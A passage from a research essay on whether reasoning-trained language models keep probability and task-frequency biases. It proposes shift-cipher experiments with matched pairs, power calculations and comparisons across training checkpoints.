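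On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, sharpening raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points in three base models, and reinforcement learning raised it far more. On the harder AIME problems, sharpening gave no consistent improvement. This may partly reflect a flaw in the method, because the sharpened model more often kept generating text without giving a final answer.

In one experiment, researchers let a 4-billion-parameter base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Changing only the base model's opening word to "Alright", which the trained model always used, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

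So reinforcement learning had changed a few of the base model's preferences instead of only strengthening them. The base model could supply the other 96% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Each substituted token also affected what came after it, and the solutions became almost twice as long. The experiment shows that a model can reason much better while most of its word-by-word preferences stay close to its base model's. It didn't test whether the few changes help the model with unlikely answers, because it didn't vary how likely the right answer was.

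#### A first look at a 7-billion-parameter model

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also gave their puzzle to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which learned its habits from ordinary pretraining text. They compared the base model with versions from three later stages of tuning. In the final version, the more strongly a tool was associated with an obstacle, the less often the model switched to another tool when it failed. After one failure, it switched 95% of the time when the association was weak and 74% when it was strong.

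Post-training made the model switch more readily after a failure, but it also widened the differences in strength between associations. Part of the gap between 95% and 74% existed before any failure, because the model was already less inclined to try another tool where the association was strong. The final model won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so the researchers could not run reinforcement learning on the puzzle itself. The comparison also combines several kinds of tuning, so it does not show how much of the change came from training on rewards.

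## What should one predict from a mixture of training objectives?

To predict whether a model that went through several kinds of training will still show probability effects, one has to assume which kind of training matters most for the task. Different assumptions imply different patterns of errors.

McCoy and colleagues end their study of o1 by arguing that a complete teleological analysis must include every type of optimization applied to a system. They attribute o1's higher scores to its training to reason, and the remaining probability effects to next-word prediction. Both points are reasonable, but if the effects had vanished, the same view could have explained that too, by supposing that the reasoning training had outweighed the other training.

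### Prediction or explanation after the fact?

McCoy and colleagues derived the direction of each effect from next-word prediction alone. They also predicted that input probability would matter less than output probability, except where a model has to recall the answer. Any of these predictions could have failed. Predictions are harder to test when a second objective works against the first, because the result depends on how strongly each objective influences the model, and nobody outside OpenAI could measure that for o1.

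Suppose two versions of a task take the same steps, and reinforcement learning covered both equally. The mixture view still rules out a model reliably doing better on the version that is rarer in text, because neither next-word prediction nor a reward for correct answers would favor that version. Some other influence would have to explain such a result.

Some recent work on reinforcement learning comes closer to predicting results in advance. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used their count of successful groups to predict that about 15 of the 20 runs with a larger training budget would learn the rare move, and 15 did. The count came from before training, but they had used the results of finished runs to fit the curve that converts it into odds. A version of the formula fitted to several training recipes also worked for new recipes within the range tested, but not for recipes outside it, such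 as those with lower learning rates.

Qu proposes to classify each task before reinforcement learning by measuring how often the base model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each step separately. If it does well on both, reinforcement learning should mainly raise accuracy on the first attempt. If it knows the steps but almost never combines them, training may stall without worked examples. If it lacks the steps, it needs to learn them first. Researchers could apply this to a common cipher and a rare one, and write down the gap they expect between the two before training.

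### Separating skill from the prior

The Bayesian argument also helps to distinguish the possible effects of further training. For a right answer with a single wrong rival, it gives

odds of the right answer = skill × (prior ratio)^w

Skill is how strongly the input favors the right answer over the rival. The prior ratio is how probable the right answer is as text compared with the rival, and w is the weight the model gives that ratio. A weight of 1 is ordinary Bayesian inference, a weight of 0 ignores the prior, and a weight above 1 exaggerates it.

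In the invented cases below, a likely answer is ten times as probable as its rival, and an unlikely answer is one-tenth as probable.

| Invented case | Skill | Weight w | Accuracy, likely answers | Accuracy, unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| More skill | 100 | 1 | 99.9% | 91% |
| Prior ignored | 10 | 0 | 91% | 91% |
| Stronger pull toward likely text | 10 | 2 | 99.9% | 9% |
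| More skill and a stronger pull | 100 | 2 | 99.99% | 50% |

More skill reduces the gap from 49 percentage points to 9 without changing the weight of the prior. On items hard enough to bring skill back down to 10, the gap would return to 49 points. Ignoring the prior removes the gap but lowers accuracy on likely answers to 91%, because the prior had been helping with those answers.

The ratio between the odds for likely and unlikely answers depends on the weight, not on skill. It is 100 in the first two rows, 1 when the model ignores the prior, and 10,000 in the last two rows.

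In the shift cipher test, GPT-4's odds of a correct answer were about 7 times as high for likely messages as for unlikely ones. For o1-preview, they were about 13 times as high. With roughly 100 messages per condition, the difference between 7 and 13 could easily be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the prior had less weight in o1-preview. The simplest explanation is that o1-preview is much better at the cipher than GPT-4 but is still biased toward likely text. These estimates are rough because real messages have many possible alternatives, and the two models ran at different temperatures.

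### Five assumptions and their predictions

If pretraining dominates, accuracy should rise with how common a task is in web text, even among tasks that the model practiced equally in reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning dominates, accuracy should depend on how often that training included the task and how often the model solved it, since failed attempts receive no reward.

The same reasoning applies to answers. Rewarding a model for decoding ordinary English should preserve its tendency to produce ordinary English. If the rewarded messages were random strings, that tendency would reduce its reward, and training should weaken it.

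The table's other assumptions are about skill and the weight of the prior. The "odds ratio" is the one described above, which compares likely with unlikely answers.

| Assumption | Expected pattern | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dominates | Gaps follow frequency in web text | A task that is rare on the web stays harder after equal practice |
| Reinforcement learning dominates | Gaps follow how often the model practiced and solved the task | A rare task with heavy practice overtakes a common one with none |
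| Reasoning only improves the likelihood | Gaps shrink with skill and return on harder items | The odds ratio stays the same as accuracy rises |
| Reasoning also reduces the weight of the prior | Output probability matters less at every level of difficulty | The odds ratio falls toward 1, even on hard items |
| Preference tuning adds a pull toward typical text | Output probability matters more, but task frequency need not | The odds ratio rises between the versions before and after this tuning |

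Several of these could be true of one model. Preference tuning might strengthen the pull toward likely text while reinforcement learning raises skill, as in the last row of the invented cases. Accuracy on unlikely answers would then be the same as in the base model, and someone who tested only those answers would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues provide some evidence on the first two assumptions. Some rules in their puzzle game appeared in 90,000 of the 9 million pretraining games and others in 900. The base models had learned the rare rules less well, and their choices responded less to each failure. During reinforcement learning, the models practiced all the rules equally often, and the rare ones caught up. This favors the second assumption, at least for small models and for rules that depend on one shared skill.

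However, a task probably needs some minimum exposure in pretraining for practice to help. In the arithmetic experiments by Zhang and colleagues, equal practice failed to help with a type of story that was almost absent from pretraining. Together, the two results suggest that tasks above some threshold of exposure would end up about equally easy, while tasks below it would stay out of reach. If pretraining alone determined accuracy, accuracy should rise more gradually with frequency. Testing many variants of one task, from common to extremely rare, could distinguish these patterns.

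Unequal practice on two kinds of problem doesn't always leave a gap in accuracy between them either. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on evaluation and inversion problems, mixed in proportions of 50–50, 75–25 and 90–10. The share of solutions that used forward reasoning closely matched the share of evaluation problems, but accuracy was nearly perfect with all three mixtures. The model had learned to match its method to the problem. A method can therefore become more common only because the problems it suits are more common.

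The second assumption is also the easiest to misuse. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their reinforcement learning problems, so whenever a model does well on a rare task, someone can suggest that it was trained on that task. That may be true of the unusual cipher on which o1 did well, but outsiders can't check. Testing this explanation requires a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, or one that the researchers train themselves.

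### Are the effects specific to autoregression?

Autoregression is probably not the only training objective that shapes a model's behavior, as McCoy and colleagues concede. They focus on it because it is central to current models, and leave other objectives to future work.

Their derivation supports this concession because it uses the probability of a whole output given an input and doesn't depend on predicting tokens from left to right. A network trained to fill in missing words would also learn which strings are likely, so by the same argument it should show similar effects. If such a network had the same training text and comparable skill but no probability effects, that would be evidence that autoregression itself matters.

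Effects of task frequency should be even more general, because reinforcement learning is also a form of statistical learning and should produce frequency effects based on the problems it trains on. Even if this training removed all influence of web frequencies, a model might still do worse on the tasks it had practiced least. A task-frequency effect in a reasoning model therefore does not necessarily come from next-word prediction.

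People show similar tendencies. McCoy and colleagues cite research showing that people did better on a task they had trained on than on a similar new one, and that they processed likely sentences more easily. Ku and colleagues describe a related bias in logical reasoning that people share with language models. People are more inclined to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, although validity doesn't depend on content.

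However, the effects in GPT-4 were sometimes much larger than one would expect from a person. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29. A person who could reliably count 30 letters could almost certainly count 29. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are generally less sensitive to probability, but they didn't test people on the same items, so they make no strong claim about the difference.

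Their reason for this suspicion also applies to reasoning models. People can use working memory and explicit reasoning to apply one abstract procedure to every version of a task, such as every shift in a shift cipher. A reasoning trace gives a model a rough equivalent of both. On this account, learning to reason should help most with rare versions of familiar tasks, which is where o1 improved most. It should help less with unlikely answers, because a model can carry out the right procedure and still assign a low probability to an unusual result.

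### Could scale explain the improvement on rare tasks?

Newer models are often larger as well as better trained, and larger models learn rarer tasks. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain this as competition for limited space. They prove, in a simplified model, that a network with room for N features keeps the N most useful, where a feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task.

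For example, suppose a common task makes up 99% of the training data and a rare one makes up 1%. In each task, the second feature contributes a quarter as much as the first, the third a ninth as much, and so on. The rare task's first feature then has a usefulness of 0.01, which falls between the common task's ninth feature (about 0.012) and its tenth (0.0099). A network with room for only nine features will use them all for the common task and learn nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. A network with room for ten will also learn the rare task's first feature.

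Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. One task was to learn an arbitrary order for 100 tokens, and the other was addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock. The examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones did, and did well on examples they had not seen in training.

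Part of the reason was that updates from ordinary text overwrote most of what small models had learned about the rare task before they saw another example of it. Larger models kept more and could build on it with the next example.

A larger base model could therefore have a smaller gap between rot-13 and rot-12 before any reinforcement learning. This is a serious rival explanation for the improvement from GPT-4 to later models, whose sizes are mostly secret. It can't be the only explanation, because reinforcement learning also greatly improves models without changing their size. Huang and colleagues note that they did not test their account on larger language models or on extremely rare tasks.

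Scale may do less to reduce the influence of familiar associations. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players can rewrite rules such as "Wall is Stop". They gave models unfamiliar rules and compared the probability of the correct move under each rule with that of the familiar move, the one suggested by the word's usual meaning. In the largest Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, the correct move was 18 percentage points less probable than the familiar one. The 8-billion-parameter version was less biased toward the familiar move.

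This result is a reason not to assume that every influence of pretraining fades as models get larger, although it is not quite an output-probability effect, because the prompt contradicted what the models had learned about walls or lava. The models also had to choose a move without reasoning first. But probability effects have persisted in a larger model too, since GPT-4 still showed those found in the smaller GPT-3.5.

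To separate the effects of scale and reinforcement learning, researchers could compare several sizes of base model from one family, each before and after the same reinforcement learning. The gap on rare tasks should shrink as the base models get larger if scale is responsible, or after reinforcement learning at each size if that training is responsible.

### Do tuned models still estimate the probability of text?

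Wagner and Abend question whether tuned models should behave like models of text. If a tuned model is meant to give the best response, as in their coin example, it should show no output-probability effect on a cipher, and any remaining effect would be a failure to meet that goal.

But aiming at the best response removes the effect only if the model is certain of the answer. Even an ideal responder should use the prior when it is uncertain, because likely messages are right more often. It should choose the most probable candidate every time. In the earlier invented example of a rare word and its more common near-miss, that policy did worse on the rare word than sampling.

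Training for correct responses can thus make probability effects disappear on easy items and become more extreme on hard ones. The same pattern appears if reasoning only improves the likelihood, so accuracy alone can't show whether a model is still estimating text or optimizing for correct responses. Changing the test population might distinguish the two. If the prompt states that most of the messages are random words, a model optimizing for correct responses should stop favoring ordinary sentences, while a model with a fixed preference for likely text would keep favoring them.

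### What changes when a model can run code

McCoy and colleagues suggested running code as a remedy for o1's probability effects. They also noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it ran code. They argue that this supports their view, because a next-word predictor should do poorly on such tasks and Python should do well. The argument is fair if the benefit comes from running the program, but not if writing the code is enough, since the model itself would then have overcome the problem.

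An earlier experiment couldn't settle this. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) gave GPT-4 letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet that began x, y, l, k, w. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", the last letter has moved one place along, and the solver must make the same change to another string. GPT-4 did worse than people when it couldn't use code and about as well as people when it could. It used the code mainly to look up each letter's position, so Webb and colleagues conclude that its difficulty was with counting, not with analogies.

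However, the version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) isolates the effect of running the program. After a reasoning model had succeeded on one step with a program, the researchers left the program and its output in the conversation but told the model it could run no more code. Two models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, then performed near chance, even though they could read a correct program and revise their answers. The smaller model's accuracy went from 0.2% to 0% as it revised, and the larger model's stayed at 0.4%.

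Code can sometimes help a model that doesn't run it. When Xu and colleagues wrote the rules of Baba Is You as code instead of sentences, the largest Llama 3 model changed from favoring the familiar move by 18 points to favoring the correct one by 29. They argue that code strips words such as "wall" of their usual associations. The code may also have been clearer than the sentences because it stated exactly how each rule changed the game. Choosing one move takes much less work than carrying out a long calculation, so this result doesn't conflict with the one on tool use.

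A system that combines a model with a Python interpreter can therefore show no probability effect even though the model inside it still does. Someone who only needs a message decoded cares about the system's accuracy, but a perfect score with code provides very little evidence about what reinforcement learning did to the model.

Probability can affect the combined system too. The model has to decide to write a program, copy the ciphertext into it exactly, and copy the result into its answer. The ciphertext is always an improbable string, and the result may be one too. A model could run a correct program that prints "staz" and still report "stay", or reject the output as a bug because it isn't English. If the model has kept its bias toward likely text, the few remaining errors should occur mostly in this copying and checking, and more often when the decoded message is improbable.

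## How can the effects be measured in a model that is almost always right?

A researcher can make the items hard enough that the model starts to fail, while keeping the two conditions alike in everything except probability. Reasoning tokens and the kinds of mistakes the model makes may also differ between the conditions, even when accuracy does not. The test described here uses shift ciphers because a researcher can vary the frequency of the cipher and the probability of the message separately. A similar design would work for sorting or reversing lists.

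### Choosing the pairs

To test the effect of task frequency, the researcher encodes the same messages with a shift of 3, which is common, and with shifts of 2 and 4, which are rarer. If only the amount of counting mattered, accuracy at 3 should fall between the other two. If a model does better at 3 than at both neighbors, the difficulty of counting can't explain why. None of these shifts has the symmetry that complicates results on rot-13.

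To test the effect of output probability, the researcher shuffles all but the first and last words of an ordinary sentence and encodes both versions with the same shift. The two messages contain the same words and letters, so they take the same steps to decode.

Another way to measure the effects is to change a single word. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, replaced one word in sentences from novels with a near-synonym. In over 90% of pairs, a language model gave the original a higher probability, by a factor of about 1.5 per token on average, or about 400 over 15 tokens. The gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times in the training data, so it didn't depend on memorization.

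The enciphered texts also have to match in token count. One message may take 20 tokens in one cipher and 24 in another. Prabhakar and colleagues used words that are each two tokens long in GPT-4's vocabulary, but other models may split them differently. The researcher should count tokens for the model under test and drop pairs whose counts differ by more than one or two.

### Estimating task frequency

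Infini-gram, a public index, counts how often any string appears in several open collections of text. Searching for enciphered words is better than searching for the name of a cipher, because a page can mention rot-13 without containing an example. "The" becomes "vjg" with a shift of 2, "wkh" with 3 and "xli" with 4. But "xli" is also the Roman numeral 41, so longer words are safer.

These counts can mislead in several ways. A leading space or a capital letter changes how the index divides a word into tokens, so *Counting Clues* (2025) recommends combining several forms of each term. Nik Khah points out that a count of exact matches is a minimum, since it misses copies with different punctuation. A failed query can also look like a count of zero, so each batch should include a string that the researcher knows is in the index.

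When the training data are secret, the largest risk is that the open collection used in their place doesn't resemble them. Nik Khah counted how often 747 sentences appeared in the pretraining data of two open model families and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the counts. Counts of whole tasks probably agree better than counts of single sentences, but a twofold difference in one collection still means little. The difference should be large in several collections.

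Even a good sample of the web leaves out text that developers generate themselves. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining data that includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Web counts also can't show how often a model was trained on a cipher during reinforcement learning.

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork with Olmo 3, because *The COUNT* (2026) comes with counts of short token sequences from the model's full pretraining corpus, Dolma 3.

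### Estimating output probability

Most whole sentences never appear in a corpus, so their probability has to be estimated with a language model. A separate base model is better for this than a post-trained one, because post-training changes a model's probabilities. If the model under test is open, its own base model is better still.

Prabhakar and colleagues measured the probability of each word after the phrase "The word is" and an opening quotation mark. They included the closing quotation mark in the calculation. Without it, a fragment such as "sta" could score highly as the start of "stay".

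Izzo offers some support for using a model instead of raw counts. Among the larger Pythia models, two training runs on the same data agreed more closely with each other than with the frequencies in that data. But a commercial model has different training data, and its post-training may have made some unusual phrases likely. To reduce this risk, the researcher can score the sentences with two unrelated base models and keep only the pairs that both models rank the same way by a wide margin. The researcher should also write new sentences, since those from the 2023 tests may now be in training data.

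### Making the items harder

Using longer messages is a simple way to lower accuracy. If a model decoded each letter correctly 99.9% of the time, it would get a 30-letter message entirely right 97% of the time, a 300-letter message 74% of the time, and a 1,000-letter message 37% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues revealed frequency effects in o1 by using harder lists for sorting and less likely messages for the ciphers. Testing several message lengths would also show whether the odds ratio between likely and unlikely answers stays the same as accuracy falls. The likely and unlikely messages need to be the same length at each level.

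A researcher can run a small pilot on the common condition to find the lengths at which accuracy falls to about 90%, 75% and 60%, then fix those lengths before testing the rare condition. Choosing individual items because the model failed them would distort the results, since some of those failures were due to chance.

### Running the test

Code tools and web search should be off, since a short program decodes every shift equally well. The model version, effort setting and prompt should stay the same, and the two conditions should run in a mixed order in case the developer changes something partway through. The token limit should be high, and answers that reach it should be counted separately.

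The prompt matters most for shuffled sentences, because a model may reasonably assume that messages make sense. Running the test with and without a statement that half the messages have their words in random order would show how much of the effect comes from this assumption.

Models may misuse such a statement, though. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them how common each kind was. Base models adjusted their odds by less than this information justified, and most post-trained models by more. A tuned model might therefore overreact to the warning and favor strange messages.

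Each item should be run several times at the model's normal temperature. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can exaggerate the differences between items.

### Classifying the mistakes

For each attempt, the researcher records whether the answer is right, how many reasoning tokens the model used and what kind of mistake it made, if any. The most specific sign of an output-probability effect is a mistake that replaces the right answer with more probable text. A wrong shift, a missing word or a badly formatted answer can have many other causes.

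Some mistakes produce more likely text by accident. If a model writes "stay" for "staz", the error may reflect a bias toward real words or a miscount by one letter. GPT-4's decoding of "chanted" as "changed" is also ambiguous, because rot-13 turns t into g, and copying that letter without decoding it would give the same result. The same two words make a better test with a shift of 3, because neither a miscount by one nor an undecoded letter would turn t into g.

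For a baseline, a computer can make random letter changes to the right answer, matching the number of changes in each real mistake. A base model then estimates the probability of the right answer, the random mistakes and the real ones. If real mistakes are more probable than the right answer much more often than random mistakes are, chance is a poor explanation.

### How many items?

A common standard is 80% power at a 5% threshold. This means the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For two separate groups of items with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is about

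n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Difference to detect | Items per condition |
|---|---|
| 98% and 96% accuracy | 1,140 |
| 70% and 60% accuracy | 350 |
| 20% more reasoning tokens | 120 |

The last row is based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithms of the token counts. Logarithms are useful because a few very long traces can dominate an ordinary average.

The same effect is much easier to detect on harder items. A drop from 98% to 96% accuracy roughly halves the odds of a right answer. If the same effect on the odds appeared on items where the common condition scored 70%, the rare condition would score about 53%, and about 130 items per condition would be enough to detect the difference.

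#### What pairing saves

Some messages are harder than others in any cipher. If the two conditions use different messages, one condition may get more of the hard ones by chance. Using each message in both conditions and analyzing the difference within each pair removes much of this noise.

Miller gives a formula for paired tests with repeated attempts. In the invented example below, accuracy is 70% in one condition and 60% in the other. Differences between messages account for somewhat less than half of the variation in scores, and message difficulty has a correlation of 0.5 between the two conditions.

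| Design | Items per condition, 1 attempt each | Items per condition, 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 353 | 177 |
| Matched pairs | 275 | 98 |

Pairing reduces the number of items and runs needed. Repeating each item reduces the number of items further but increases the number of runs, since 98 pairs with 10 attempts take 1,960 runs and 275 pairs with one attempt take 550. Repetition is therefore most useful when good pairs are hard to write. For token counts, a correlation of 0.5 within pairs would cut the number needed from about 120 items per condition to 60 pairs.

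Pairing can help more when the two sides of a pair are very similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers comparisons between two models on the same 164 coding problems. Analyzing the models separately with one attempt per problem can detect a gap of about 11 points, while pairing the results and averaging over many attempts can detect a gap of 2 to 4 points.

Attempts at the same message are not independent, so the analysis has to treat them as a group. Miller found that ignoring such groups in one reading test with several questions per passage shrank the standard error to about a third of its proper size. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates sample sizes and can account for items that are hard in both conditions.

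### Finding the cause with checkpoints

Testing one finished model can show that an effect exists, but not which stage of training caused or reduced it. Researchers can find the stage by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved at different points in training. Running the same items on the base model, the instruction-tuned version and the version after reinforcement learning would show when the effect changed.

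Few developers publish enough for this. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits 41 base-model releases and classes 14 as open source or reproducible. The other 27 released their parameters but gave limited access to the data and code. Four families are especially useful as of late 2026: Olmo 3 (Ettinger and colleagues), a Swiss family described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on AMD's chips and described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), and K2-Horizon.

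| Family | Parameters | Published checkpoints | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Base, supervised tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Base model has already seen reasoning traces |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 and 70 billion | Base, supervised tuning, reinforcement learning, final model | Preference tuning comes after reinforcement learning |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | Six, from pretraining to reinforcement learning | Last stage also includes distillation |
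| K2-Horizon | 0.9 to 375 billion | 380 across six models | Largest model merges several separately trained versions |

All four families have open pretraining data or published data mixtures. For later training stages, K2-Horizon's developers released the tools for regenerating the data but not the data themselves.

Each model family suits a slightly different question. Olmo 3 includes 7-billion-parameter versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so researchers can separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of instruction tuning. Four K2-Horizon models had the same pretraining data, so comparing them can help separate the effects of scale from those of training. Apertus 1.5 has a setting in its prompt format that turns reasoning on or off, so researchers can test the same parameters with and without a written reasoning trace.

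The base model may need worked examples to do the task, so every checkpoint should get the same ones. The base model will also fail at lengths that the final model handles easily. The test should therefore cover a wide range of lengths, and odds ratios should be compared at lengths where both checkpoints get some items right and some wrong. Detecting a 10-point change in the accuracy gap between conditions from one checkpoint to another takes about 700 items per condition when accuracies are 60% to 70%, twice as many as detecting a 10-point gap at one checkpoint.

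The checkpoints also have to come from one line of training. *Coopshift* (2026) gives the example of InternLM2, whose tuned version came from InternLM2-Base. A separate release, called simply InternLM2, had extra pretraining, so using it as the starting point would mix the effects of that pretraining with those of tuning.

Intermediate checkpoints can show at which stage of training a change happened. In Laubrock's study, post-training made models worse on average at telling human from AI text. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change happened during supervised tuning. Comparing only the first and last versions could not have ruled out reinforcement learning as the cause.

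A training stage usually changes several things at once, so a controlled training run would be stronger evidence. A researcher could take two copies of one instruction-tuned checkpoint and reward both for decoding ciphers, using ordinary sentences for one and random words for the other. If the rewarded text matters, the second copy should show the smaller output-probability effect.

### Reading a null result

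If a model gets everything right in both conditions, the test has not measured the effect. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a letter-counting task on which two Claude models scored 500 out of 500 both with and without reasoning. The paper calls these models untestable instead of reporting that reasoning had no effect. Even with 500 right answers, the true error rate in each condition could be as high as about 0.6%, so one condition could have several times the error rate of the other.

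When the model does make errors, a difference that is not statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small. The researcher should decide in advance the largest gap that would count as negligible, then check whether the results rule out anything larger. At about 70% accuracy, if the conditions use separate groups of items, showing that a gap is under 10 points takes about 360 items per condition, and showing that it is under 5 points takes about 1,440.

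The test must also be able to detect an effect that exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method with two checks: a case with a known effect, and a comparison of two samples from the same model, which should show no effect. For shift ciphers, an older open assistant such as Llama 3.1 could provide the known effect. Two random halves of the common condition should show no difference.

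A null result for task frequency is harder to interpret than one for output probability. The cipher assumed to be rare may have been common in the model's undisclosed training data, or reinforcement learning may have trained the model equally on both ciphers. Repeating the test on Olmo 3 would help check both possibilities, because its training data is public, including the data used for reinforcement learning.

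Suppose accuracy falls to about 70% in both conditions, the odds ratio stays close to 1, the token counts match, and the model's wrong answers are no more probable as text than random wrong answers. That would be strong evidence that the model has no meaningful probability effect on this task.
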